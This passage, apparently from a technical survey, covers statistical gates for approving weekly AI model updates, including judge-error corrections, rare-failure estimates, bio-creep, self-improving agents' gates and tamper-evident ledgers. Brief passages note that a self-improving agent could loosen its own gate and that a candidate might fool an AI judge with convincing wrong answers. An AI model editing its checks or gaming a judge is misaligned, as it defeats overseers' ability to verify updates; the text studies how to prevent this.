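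They therefore test whether more answers flip in one direction than the other, much like the coin-toss test in *The Frontier Must Grow*. In the version that lost accuracy, roughly 1,240 answers went from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right. If flips in either direction were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 50,000 tests. In the other version, the flips were almost evenly split.

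For an assistant, even disagreement is hard to measure, because two models rarely write identical text. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest comparing the type of outcome, such as whether each version answers, declines, passes the request to a person or authorises an action. This would detect a change in how often the assistant refuses, but not a correct answer that had become wrong. Comparing correctness would detect that too, but someone would have to grade both answers in every case, so most of the reduction in labelling would be lost. An AI model could first filter out pairs with the same meaning, though it might miss a small but important difference.

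Many developers will want a smaller test than ease.ml/ci requires. The usual formula for comparing two models on the same questions, as Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets it out, is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / d²

where d is the difference to detect and σ² is the variance of the per-question differences. The two constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If 10% of scores flip, detecting a one-point difference takes about 7,800 questions. However, a gate that passed every candidate without a statistically significant loss would accept about one in five of those that were a full point worse.

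Public benchmarks often fall short even of this lower standard. Kotawala found that MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions, was too small to separate four of the nine adjacent pairs among the top ten models. The number rose to six when he accounted for questions on the same subject tending to go right or wrong together. The formulas assume independent cases, so six wordings of one question provide less evidence than six separate questions.

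### When a gate helps on average

Whether a one-in-five error rate is acceptable depends on what the errors cost. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, give a simple condition. Accepted updates improve the system on average only if

(share of good candidates × chance of accepting them × gain) > (share of bad candidates × chance of accepting them × loss)

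Suppose 30% of candidates are good, the gate accepts 80% of those, and each one accepted adds one unit of benefit. The left side is then 0.3 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.24. Suppose also that each bad candidate that gets through does five units of harm. If the gate accepts 5% of bad candidates, the right side is 0.7 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.175, and the pipeline gains 0.065 units per candidate. If it accepts 10%, the right side doubles to 0.35, the pipeline loses 0.11 units per candidate, and the developer would do better to keep the incumbent. The pipeline breaks even when the gate accepts just under 7% of bad candidates.

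A reliability of 99.99% covers bad luck in drawing the test cases, but not harm of a kind that the cases don't test, so the gate may accept more than 0.01% of bad candidates. Cheng and colleagues saw such harm in an experiment with an agent that repaired small programs. The model's weights stayed fixed, but after each round the agent could revise a short written instruction to itself, and a gate tested the revision on the kind of task that had prompted it. In each of eight runs, the gate accepted one revision, which also passed hidden tests on that kind of task. But when the agent used the revisions for every kind of task, six of the eight lowered its overall score.

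The size of the loss also affects how strict the gate should be. In 27 further runs, the researchers compared the strict gate with a looser one that looked only at average results on visible tests. When the agent used each instruction only for the kind of task it came from, the looser gate accepted 287 updates, 11 of which lowered the next overall score. The strict gate accepted 63, none of them harmful, but average performance was higher with the looser gate, at 0.884 against 0.848. When one instruction applied to every task, 71 of the looser gate's 151 accepted updates were harmful, and the strict gate did better, at 0.785 against 0.744. A weekly weight update reaches every task and every user, so it is more like the shared instruction and probably needs the stricter gate.

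### Adding a second gate

If one gate accepts 10% of bad candidates, adding a second gate with the same error rate reduces this to 1% only if the two gates make their mistakes independently. If both accept the same bad candidates, the rate stays at 10%.

Partial overlap gives a result in between. If two gates each accept a share β of bad candidates and their mistakes have a correlation of φ, the share that passes both is β² + φβ(1 − β). Cheng and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.164 between the errors of their visible tests and those of their stronger private tests. With that correlation and β at 10%, about 2.5% of bad candidates would pass both gates, compared with 1% if the gates were independent.

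In their data, the second gate added even less protection. The private tests wrongly approved 12 of 479 comparisons, and also requiring a pass on the visible tests changed none of the decisions. The visible tests had approved the same 12, along with many other bad updates. A low correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that an extra gate adds protection. The developer should check how many of the first gate's mistakes the second one catches.

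If the same AI judge grades two sets of questions, both miss the errors that judge misses, and two sets written by the same team may leave out the same topics. Running the candidate's code and having a specialist read its answers are more likely to fail in different ways. Every extra gate also rejects some good candidates. Two independent gates that each accept 80% of good candidates together accept 64%, which lowers the left side of the condition from 0.24 to 0.19.

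### Graded answers

Hoeffding's inequality works for any score with fixed limits, so a developer can rescale a five-star rating to run from 0 to 1. The saving from disagreements mostly disappears, though, because two answers often get slightly different scores instead of tying on most cases.

Turning the ratings into passes and fails would make the simple test usable again, but Kübler and colleagues found that this discards useful information. They recommend a permutation test, which typically shuffles the scores between the two models many times and counts how often the shuffled scores show a gap as large as the real one.

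Kotawala's formula also covers graded scores. If the difference between two models' ratings of the same request has a standard deviation of one star, detecting an average change of 0.05 stars takes about 3,100 requests, each answered by both models. Costa's system used 0.05 stars as its threshold and had fewer than four sessions per edit.

### AI judges that make mistakes

Developers often have an AI model grade the answers, since people can't read tens of thousands of them each week. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the judge's errors distort a score. If the judge recognises a share q₁ of correct answers and a share q₀ of incorrect ones, a model with true accuracy θ will on average receive a score of

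p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) · θ + (1 − q₀)

In their example, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. A model that is right 60% of the time then scores 66%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 78%. The developer can correct the score by solving the equation for θ, but must first estimate q₀ and q₁ from answers that people have also graded. By Lee and colleagues' formula, estimating the 80% model's accuracy to within five points takes about 560 such answers, if half are correct. Estimating it to within one point takes about 14,000.

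Comparing two models is easier, because the same errors affect both scores. With this judge, a true difference of one point appears as 0.6 points, so the gate needs about 2.8 times as many cases. The better model still tends to score higher, but this assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models. If a candidate learns to write more convincing wrong answers, and the judge rejects 65% of them instead of 70%, the score of a model that is right 80% of the time rises by one point with no real improvement. The risk is greatest when the same judge also supplied the reward in training.

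In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) study a different kind of rule, which requires a model's failure rate to be below a fixed limit. They use a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's error rates, then apply the judge to a much larger set. The pass mark allows for uncertainty in those estimates, so the chance of certifying a model whose failure rate is above the limit stays below a chosen level, such as 5%.

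If the limit is 5% unsafe answers, and a judge catches 90% of unsafe answers but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, the judge would flag 14% of the answers from a model exactly at the limit. With 10,000 judge labels and only 100 human labels, Feng and colleagues' formula lowers the pass mark to about 9% of answers flagged. Even a perfectly safe model would fail, because the judge would flag 10% of its answers. With 1,000 human labels, a model could pass if its true failure rate were below about 2.9%. Using the 1,000 human labels alone, it could pass with a rate below about 3.9%, so this judge makes the test worse. If the judge wrongly flagged only 1% of safe answers, a model could pass with a rate below about 4.2%, and the judge would be worth using.

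All these corrections treat the human labels as correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the annotators make mistakes, the estimated error rates reflect the judge's agreement with them rather than its accuracy. Having two people label some of the same answers would give the developer a rough idea of how serious the problem is.

### Changing traffic

Even with perfect grading, a test set represents only the requests it was drawn from. Renggli and colleagues assume that the mix of cases stays the same, and their system can't detect changes in that mix. If 5% of conversations move to a subject missing from the test set, and the candidate is 20 points worse than the incumbent on that subject, overall accuracy falls by one point. That would use up the whole margin in the earlier example without affecting the test result.

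Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on a permanent set, to check whether old abilities have survived, and on a fresh set that reflects new conditions. A weekly pipeline can draw the fresh set from recent conversations kept out of training. Fresh cases also avoid the drawback of revealing results, since a developer can't adapt a candidate to questions that nobody has collected yet. Fresh sets for 32 weekly tests would take about 2,900 labels a week, or 93,000 in total, if people label only the disagreements. A reused set would need at most 67,700 in total, but the extra labels seem worthwhile because fresh cases reflect what users currently ask.

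### Rare and severe failures

Under the average-gain condition, enough small benefits can outweigh any harm. Abbas and colleagues reject this for harms that nobody can sensibly put a value on, such as revealing a patient's records. They would limit the probability of each such harm separately for each affected group, and every release would have to stay within those limits, however useful it is. This seems the right approach, but low limits are hard to verify.

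If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n tests is (1 − p)^n. In the earlier example with 1 million conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 would harm about ten users a day. A test of 2,000 cases would miss it 98% of the time. A clean result on 2,000 cases shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 in 670, which would still allow about 1,500 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that tests before release can miss failures because live requests often outnumber test cases by orders of magnitude.

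Some rare failures consist of several steps. To leak a password, for example, an agent might have to open the wrong file, copy the password into a message and send the message to an outsider. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) draws on an older method called multilevel splitting, which estimates the probability of each step among runs that have already reached the previous one. If the three probabilities are 2%, 5% and 1%, multiplying them gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of the whole failure. The developer can measure each step with thousands of runs, while measuring the whole failure directly would take hundreds of thousands.

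Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate how often rare failures occur by first making them common. In their main example, they fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to compare secret tokens without revealing information through timing. The original and fine-tuned models typically produced no insecure versions in 2,000 attempts. Showing that fine-tuning had made the insecure version rarer took a few hundred thousand attempts in total.

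ALE calculates how fine-tuning changed the probability of each possible next token, then pushes the model in the opposite direction until it fails often. In one batch at that setting, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed, or about 12%. The token probabilities of those failures show how quickly the failure rate falls as the push weakens, so ALE can extrapolate back to the real model. If each step back toward the real model cut the rate fivefold, for example, 5.5 steps would bring it from 12% to about 1 in 58,000. If each step cut it only fourfold, the estimate would be about 1 in 17,000, so a small error in the rate of decline can change the result substantially. Of 41 estimates checked against direct measurement, 37 were within a factor of three. The method needed at most about 1,000 labelled attempts, plus a larger unlabelled scan, for failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

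ALE requires the full token probabilities of both versions, which a developer has. But it only estimates how often a predefined failure occurs on given prompts, and it works only if reversing the update makes that failure common. Reversing an update about software libraries may not make leaks of personal data common. The estimates can also be off by up to a factor of three, which is too much to tell whether a weekly update has raised a rare risk by half. For failures that nobody has thought to define, passing the gate is weak evidence of safety, so staged release has to provide most of the protection.

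## Keeping quality from slipping over many approvals

A gate that is usually accurate on each candidate can still let quality fall over a year of weekly releases, partly by chance. Suppose the gate wrongly approves 5% of candidates that are no better than the incumbent. If 52 such candidates come up in a year, the gate has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95^52) of approving at least one, and it approves 2.6 on average.

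Quality can also slip when every approval is correct. A gate that allows a loss of up to one point may correctly approve a candidate that is half a point worse than the current model. If this happens every week, the model loses 26 points in a year. Statisticians who study drug trials call this bio-creep. A new drug may be approved because a trial found it not much worse than the existing treatment, and a later trial may then compare another drug with the new one. After several rounds, the approved drug can be much worse than the original treatment.

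### Why the latest model is a poor yardstick

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated bio-creep in software that classifies patients as ill or healthy. They tracked sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it raised at least one of these measures and lowered neither by more than a margin of 0.05.

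They designed one simulation to provoke the problem. Each candidate was worse than the current model by half the margin (0.025) on one measure and better by a quarter of the margin (0.0125) on the other, with the two measures swapping roles from one candidate to the next. If the developer approves every candidate, both measures fall by 0.0125 every two updates. After 16 updates, each has fallen by 0.10, twice the margin. The table gives averages over 50 runs of 200 steps.

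| Policy | Rule | Updates approved | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Keep the first model | 0 | 0.788 | 0.787 |
| Blind | Approve everything | All | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |
| Baseline | Test against the first model | 1.2 | 0.779 | 0.778 |
| Reset | Test against the latest approved model | 8.9 | 0.715 | 0.719 |
| BAC | Test against every approved model, with a limit on the number of bad approvals | 1.0 | 0.778 | 0.781 |
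| BABR | As BAC, but with a looser limit after proven improvements | 0.9 | 0.777 | 0.782 |

Reset fails because its reference point falls with each approval. The second candidate looks acceptable compared with the first because it gains on one measure and stays within the margin on the other. But both of its measures are 0.0125 below the original model's. BAC also compares each candidate with the original, so it approved about one update and then stopped.

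Comparing each candidate with every approved model also limits the total decline. Unless a test result is wrong, no approved model can be more than one margin below the best earlier one on any measure. In the weekly example, the total decline would be at most one point instead of 26.

Baseline did well here only because the first model was a good reference. In another simulation, the candidates improved for 15 steps and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Almost every candidate beat the weak first model, so Baseline approved about 42 updates, including many that were worse than the model they replaced. Baseline finished at 0.749 on both measures, against 0.799 for BAC. Reset, which tests against the latest model, finished slightly higher at 0.801, so testing that way isn't always harmful. Whether it is depends on what the developer submits, which nobody knows in advance.

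### Budgeting error over a window

BAC stands for "bad approval count". The developer chooses how many bad approvals to risk, on average, within a moving window of time. Feng and colleagues used 0.2 bad approvals in a window of 15 steps. Each new candidate uses part of this budget when its tests begin, and that part becomes available again once the tests fall outside the window. Dividing the budget evenly allows each candidate an error rate of about 1.3%.

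A candidate may be compared with a dozen earlier models, but the policy doesn't have to divide the 1.3% among them. It tests the candidate against the oldest model first, then the next oldest, and stops at the first failure. A bad candidate can only be approved if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail, so the chance of approving it is no higher than the error rate of that one comparison.

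With weekly candidates, this guarantee still permits up to about 0.7 bad approvals a year. An endless window would give a lifetime guarantee, but the budget would never recover, and the tests would become so strict that almost nothing passed. This is known as "alpha-death". BABR reduces the problem by adding to the budget whenever a model proves better than the last proven improvement. Approval alone doesn't add to the budget, because a developer could then build it up by switching back and forth between two equally good models.

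This caution mostly delays improvement. When Feng and colleagues retrained a model on steadily growing data for 40 steps, Blind and BAC both reached about 0.95 on each measure. But BAC approved only about two updates, and its sensitivity over the whole period averaged 0.825, compared with 0.922 for Blind. A strict test misses small gains and approves a candidate only once they have accumulated. When every candidate was a large improvement, BAC averaged 0.753 and Blind averaged 0.790.

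After a year of approvals, the developer of a large assistant would have to run more than 50 old checkpoints on every test case for a full comparison. Testing against only the first model, the best so far and the latest would take much less compute and would probably catch most slow declines, but the formal guarantee would no longer hold. A gate for an assistant may also have 20 measures instead of two. Nearly every candidate will be better on at least one of the 20, so approval would depend almost entirely on the margins.

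### When the population changes

These guarantees assume that the patients, or users, stay much the same. Feng and colleagues tested what happens when they change by making candidates that were worse on average but better at certain times. BAC approved some of them at the wrong moments and finished about 0.14 lower on both measures than a policy of never updating.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses this problem with a method called learning-to-approve. It runs many approval strategies side by side, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that would have done well on recent data. It can also blend several candidate models instead of choosing one. Most importantly, the model may abstain from a prediction for a fixed penalty, for example by leaving the case to a doctor.

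Abstaining makes it possible to limit the average loss. If each abstention counts as a loss of 0.10 and the margin is 0.02, the average loss over the whole period stays below 0.12, however the developer builds the candidates. In Feng's simulations, the method learned to abstain when performance often dropped and to approve updates quickly when conditions were stable. But it requires correct labels for a fresh sample at every step and a known limit on how fast the population can change. The bound also covers only the average, so a year with a low average loss can still include a very bad month. An assistant can abstain by declining or by passing the request to a person, but the weekly labels would be hard to get.

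### An error budget that shrinks

Researchers have recently applied similar ideas to AI systems that modify themselves. The Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are rarely possible for a neural network, so Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test.

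The developer first freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the score and the sampling rule. Before looking at any results, the developer sets aside part of a lifetime error budget, δ. One suitable rule gives the k-th test an error rate of

α = δ / (k(k + 1))

With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83%, the tenth 0.045% and the 52nd 0.0018%. These amounts never add up to more than 5%, however many tests follow. For each test, the developer draws fresh cases, compares the two models on them, and keeps the incumbent unless the candidate passes. A failed or interrupted test still uses up its share. The probability of ever accepting a candidate that isn't better is therefore at most 5%. The rule requires real improvement and has no margin for loss, so no tolerated losses can add up over many approvals.

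By the earlier sample-size formula, the number of cases needed grows only slowly as the error rate shrinks. By Wu and colleagues' cautious formula, the 52nd test needs about twice as many cases as the first to have the same chance of recognising the same gain. But if the number of cases is fixed, small gains soon become hard to detect. In one of their calculations, with at most 512 cases, a candidate with a true gain of 0.10 had a 28.7% chance of being accepted at an error rate of 5%, and a 4.6% chance at the rate for the tenth test.

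Two kinds of simulation each covered 2,000 sequences of 40 proposals. One adjusted the settings of a program for numerical integration. In 76.5% of its sequences, a quick screen on eight cases accepted at least one change that did not improve the program. The statistical gate accepted no such changes and ended with 77.7% of tasks solved, compared with 75.8% for the screen, but it used 8.9 times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test for every proposal also made no errors and used slightly fewer evaluations than the gate.

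In the other simulation, which used artificial gains and losses, the shrinking budget reduced the share of sequences with an error from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. Nearly all the errors it prevented involved changes that had no effect. It also blocked more good updates, and the final result was worse in all four settings. These experiments therefore support careful testing of each candidate much more strongly than they support a lifetime budget.

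Wu and colleagues also tested the gate on a real image classifier. The first candidate, trained further at a lower learning rate, beat its parent by 11.9 points on 25,000 fresh draws from a fixed pool of images, and the gate accepted it. The second candidate had gained 0.43 points on the development images. On the new draws, however, only the candidate was right in 401 cases and only the incumbent was right in 405, so the gate rejected it. The rejected model was 0.04 points better than the incumbent on a separate set of images, so rejecting it sacrificed little accuracy. Each comparison took about half a minute, while all the training took about four hours. Two decisions are too few to show how often the gate errs over a long sequence.

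### Checking results as they arrive

Checking an ordinary test repeatedly and stopping as soon as the result looks clear makes a false alarm more likely, because each check is another chance for random variation to look like a real effect. If a developer checks a 5% test after each of ten equal batches, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. An anytime-valid test keeps that chance at or below 5% even if the developer checks continuously.

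The calculation works like a series of bets on the candidate. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies the stake after each case by

1 + λX

where X is 1 if only the candidate is right, −1 if only the incumbent is right, and 0 otherwise. The fraction λ, chosen beforehand, sets how much to bet. If λ is 0.5, a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. When the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The developer can therefore look after every case and accept the candidate as soon as the stake gets there.

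For an error rate of 5%, the stake must reach 20, which takes eight wins in a row. For the tenth test under the shrinking budget, the stake must reach 2,200, which takes 19 in a row. Real results mix wins and losses, so the test usually needs many more cases, but it can stop early when a candidate is much better.

In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) builds such a gate into a coding agent that edits its own instructions and step limits. The gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, draws on a fixed error budget, and records every decision as a certificate. It also subtracts an allowance for how an edit changes the agent's future data. Sengupta doesn't prove that the combination is safe. The agent solved four or five more of 52 software problems with the wider set of methods, but those runs omitted this gate because it took too long, so the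 gains aren't evidence that the gate works.

### Accepting any higher score

Many self-improving agents use a much simpler rule, the greedy gate, which accepts any candidate with a higher validation score. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured the effects of this rule over 30 rounds in which agents revised their own prompts, memory and workflow while the language model's weights stayed fixed. They tested two models on three benchmarks, two of reading questions and one of programming, and ran each model-benchmark pair five times. Each benchmark had 200 validation examples and 300 separate test examples.

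On average, 45.6% of the updates that the greedy gate accepted brought no improvement on the test examples. In the worst of the six combinations, the share was nearly two-thirds. With 300 test examples, some small gains and losses will have been misread, but that can't explain a rate this high. The agent's score also fell from earlier peaks, and its largest drop averaged 5.0 points across the six combinations.

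Their own gate, TRUST, limits the share of accepted updates that are bad, rather than the chance of accepting any bad update. They set the limit at 30% and counted an update as bad only if it lowered the true score by 10 points or more. Spreading this 30% error budget evenly over 30 rounds gives the first test an error rate of 1%. Each accepted update raises the rate for later tests by one percentage point, so after four acceptances it is 5%. A language model then reads the history and moves some of the budget towards promising candidates. The test is the betting kind, with a small correction because the validation examples are reused.

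| Average over six combinations | Greedy | TRUST |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted updates that were no improvement | 45.6% | 2.8% |
| Largest fall from an earlier peak | 4.96 points | 0.05 points |
| Final gain over the starting agent | 23.6 points | 24.8 points |

The final gains are close, and the greedy gate finished ahead in two of the six combinations. It accepted 38% to 60% of the real improvements, while TRUST accepted 11% to 21%. The greedy gate may therefore work well enough for an experiment that can return to its best version at the end, but in a product, users would experience every drop in quality along the way.

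Gao and colleagues also tried two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine. With 30 rounds and five runs per combination, each version had 900 opportunities to accept an update, but together they accepted only three. The lifetime budget was too strict for such small test sets.

TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. It would allow 30% of accepted updates to lower performance by 10 points or more each, and it puts no limit on smaller losses. The guarantee also doesn't rule out bio-creep, because TRUST, like Reset, tests each candidate only against the current version. On one benchmark, a strong correction for reused examples reduced the share of accepted updates that were no improvement from 23.3% to zero, but Gao and colleagues don't have a way to calculate the right strength from data.

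### Limiting what a candidate can become

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, add a limit on how flexible a candidate may be. A learner that can keep enlarging itself may eventually fit any finite set of examples by memorising them. Their example is a polynomial classifier that may raise its degree whenever that helps. Each increase looks justified on the available data, but without a cap the learner can become far too flexible for the number of examples.

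Their Two-Gate rule accepts a change only if it meets both conditions. The error on validation data must fall by more than 2ε + τ, where ε allows for chance and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. The new model must also stay within a family of models whose capacity, K, the developer fixed before seeing the validation data. Capacity here means the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that models in the family can label in every possible way. Ignoring constants, for n validation examples and a failure probability of δ,

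ε ≈ √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. This limits how many changes the gate can accept. If the error starts at 30%, the best model in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 changes. The developer can reuse the validation data because the allowance already covers every model in the family.

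Large models have trouble satisfying the formula. With 100,000 validation examples, a capacity of 100 and a δ of 5%, ε is about 0.03, so a candidate has to improve by more than six percentage points. A neural network's capacity is usually at least comparable to its number of weights. Even the small adapter described earlier, with 131,000 weights in one block, would push ε above 1, so no improvement could be enough. The rule is less useful as a test for a weekly release than as a warning that validation gains mean less when the system may also expand itself.

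Wang and colleagues also point out that the guarantee fails if the agent can edit the gate. A system rewarded for improvement would have a reason to loosen the gate's rule. Wu and colleagues also assume that the agent can't edit the gate, and they keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget out of the candidate's reach.

### What no automatic gate can guarantee

Better statistics can't remove every limit. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no fully general automatic gate can accept every improvement and reject every other change. They treat the current agent and the candidate as computer programs, and require the gate to reach a decision in every case.

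The proof constructs a candidate program that the gate judges wrongly. Suppose the current program gives a wrong answer to some task. The candidate runs its own copy of the gate on itself, then gives the wrong answer if the gate would approve it and the right answer if the gate would refuse it. The gate therefore either approves a change that is no improvement or refuses a real one. A standard theorem about self-referential programs guarantees that such a candidate exists for any gate.

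Several obvious fixes don't work. A gate that searches a list of proposals for any one improvement, instead of evaluating each, fails in a similar way. So does a gate that uses random numbers and may be wrong up to a third of the time, because an ordinary program could go through all the random outcomes and take the majority decision. Hiding the gate makes the troublesome candidate harder to find but doesn't eliminate it.

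Practical gates avoid the theorem by offering weaker guarantees. BAC, TRUST and the Statistical Gödel Machine all reject a candidate when the evidence is too weak, so they will miss some improvements. They also define improvement as a higher average score on a stated kind of case, not as better behaviour in every situation the model might encounter. They rely on test cases that could not have influenced how the candidate was built, except that TRUST makes an allowance for reused examples. The candidate must not be able to change the gate. Two-Gate adds its limit on capacity, and learning-to-approve adds its limit on how fast the population changes.

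Moser and colleagues show that time limits can restore both halves of the promise, but only for the measured score. A gate that runs each candidate on a finite list for a fixed time can find an improvement whenever the list contains one. The self-referring candidate no longer works because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than the time allowed.

The measured score can still rise while true quality falls. Suppose an agent solves all ten tasks in a set, but too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores 0. An update makes it solve one task quickly and fail another completely. The score rises to 1, although the agent now solves nine tasks instead of ten. After five such updates, it scores 5 and solves only five. Each update the gate approved did raise the score, and no attacker or test error was involved. Comparing each update with every earlier model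 wouldn't help, because those comparisons use the same time limit.

A test with a longer limit would expose the loss at once. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the quick test for routine decisions and running the longer one occasionally. For a weekly pipeline, this might mean a quarterly evaluation of both the original and latest models, with longer tasks and new kinds of questions. People should judge part of it, since the theorem covers only automatic gates. Feng and colleagues arrived at a similar arrangement for medical software, with automatic approvals and a full expert review every couple of years.

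## Recording each update in a tamper-evident ledger

An error budget works only if every test counts against it, including the tests that candidates failed, and comparisons with earlier models are reliable only if nobody has replaced those models or their scores. The developer keeps the records for both and may have reasons to alter them. A tamper-evident ledger lets other people detect such changes, though it can't prevent them.

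### What the ledger contains

Nobody may edit an entry after it is written, so one update needs several entries, each added when its facts become known. Every entry includes the candidate's hash, a short digital fingerprint that links the update's entries.

| Entry | Written | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | After training, before testing | Hashes of the data manifest, code, settings, parent checkpoint and candidate checkpoint; the pass rule; a hash of the holdout set |
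| Results | After testing | Every score and the number of cases behind it, including tests that crashed |
| Decision | After review | Approval or rejection, a hash of the written reasons, and the approvers' digital signatures |
| Release | At each stage | The time and the share of traffic |
| Rollback | If one happens | The time, the checkpoint restored and who ordered it |

The data manifest has one line for each training item, with its hash, its source and the dates it entered and left the buffer. The items stay in ordinary storage. The candidate's hash should cover everything that affects the answers users get, including any adapter, the system prompt and the monitoring classifiers. An approver signs an entry by using a secret key to compute a number from it, and anyone with the matching public key can check that number.

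With one candidate a week and about six entries for each, the ledger grows by roughly 300 entries a year.

### Why the rules come first and the failures stay

Suppose the pass rule allows a loss of 0.5 points and the candidate loses 0.8. If the rule is kept only in a document that staff can edit, someone under pressure can change the limit to 1 point. If the ledger also contains the original rule, the edited version won't match it.

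Recording the candidate's hash before testing prevents staff from testing one checkpoint and releasing another, or testing ten and attaching the best score to the one they prefer. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds the same order into a cryptographic protocol. The trainer fixes the checkpoint before the auditor chooses the test sequences, so the trainer can't tune the model to them.

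Rejected candidates belong in the ledger because an approval is weaker evidence of quality when it follows many rejections. Even a usually accurate gate will approve a worthless candidate by chance if it tests enough of them, and a ledger that recorded only the approval would make it look like the first attempt had passed.

A developer could still test candidates in private and log only the winner. This is harder if the holdout set is kept on a server that tests a candidate only after receiving proof of its ledger entry.

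*MathLedger* (Abdullah, 2026) describes a prototype whose learner adjusts how it reasons depending on whether a checking program accepts a piece of work, rejects it or reaches no verdict. The prototype stores accepted work in permanent blocks. It labels rejected work, attempts without a verdict and blocked updates, and stores them separately as evidence, so a reader can see what the system tried but did not learn from. It also stores a hash of the rules in force for each run, and a later check fails if the rules file no longer matches that hash.

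The experiments show only that the software can keep such records. They used a synthetic substitute for Lean, the proof checker that Abdullah plans to add. The rules were placeholders, and the checks recorded failures without blocking anything. An audit verified all 100 blocks in one snapshot, but every run failed its variance limit. Abdullah does not claim that the learner's ability improved.

### From a hash to a chain

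A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, reduces an 8-gigabyte checkpoint to 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of the file gives a very different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

A hash chain includes each entry's predecessor in its own hash:

hash of entry k = H(hash of entry k − 1, contents of entry k)

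If someone alters entry 3 in a hash chain of ten entries, the hashes of entries 3 to 10 all change. Anyone who kept the old hash of entry 10 can detect the alteration.

In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) measured the overhead of such a chain. AuditWeave is a small Python library that records the steps behind a conclusion an AI system helped to reach, from source documents through model outputs to human sign-off. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds, compared with 0.24 microseconds without hashing, and checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds. In 2,000 trials, Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted events, and the check detected every change. As Nakrani points out, detection follows from the design, so the trials tested whether the software implemented it correctly.

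The trials didn't test whether an operator could rebuild the chain undetected. By Nakrani's figures, someone who controls the storage could alter the first of 100,000 events and recompute all the later hashes in about four seconds, and the new chain would pass the check. An operator could also drop the most recent entries, leaving a shorter chain that is still valid. The remedy is to publish the latest hash somewhere outside the operator's control, which Nakrani leaves to future work.

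### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a hash chain, a reader also needs every later entry. This is manageable with 300 entries a year but slow with millions, and the later entries may be confidential. A Merkle tree solves both problems by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains.

Suppose a ledger has four entries for the update that contains the programmer's correction, covering the candidate, its results, the decision and the release. The hashes of the entries are

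a = H(0, candidate), b = H(0, results), c = H(0, decision), d = H(0, release)

The next level and the top hash, called the root, are

g = H(1, a, b), h = H(1, c, d), root = H(1, g, h)

The 0 and 1 keep the two kinds of hash distinct, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

To prove the decision is in the ledger, the operator supplies the decision and two hashes, d and g. The reader computes c from the decision, then h from c and d, then the root from g and h. If this root matches the one the operator signed, the ledger contains that decision. This inclusion proof takes 64 bytes and reveals nothing about the test results beyond a hash.

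Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, a proof for a ledger of a million entries needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer ledger contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. When the example ledger had three entries, its root was H(1, g, c). To show that the four-entry ledger extends it, the operator supplies the hashes c, d and g. The reader uses g and c to recompute the old root, and all three hashes to recompute the new one. If the operator had altered the test results between the two versions, g would have changed, and no single value of g would give both roots. With a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

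A weekly pipeline benefits most from using a Merkle tree for the data manifest. For a batch of 100,000 items, the developer could send a user 17 hashes to prove that the batch included their correction, without revealing any other user's data.

### Showing everyone the same log

This design comes from Certificate Transparency, a system for monitoring the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. If an issuer gives a certificate to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies public logs of these certificates, each a single append-only Merkle tree. Browsers are eventually meant to refuse any certificate that isn't in a log. Site owners have to check the logs for certificates they didn't request, because the logs don't detect bad certificates themselves.

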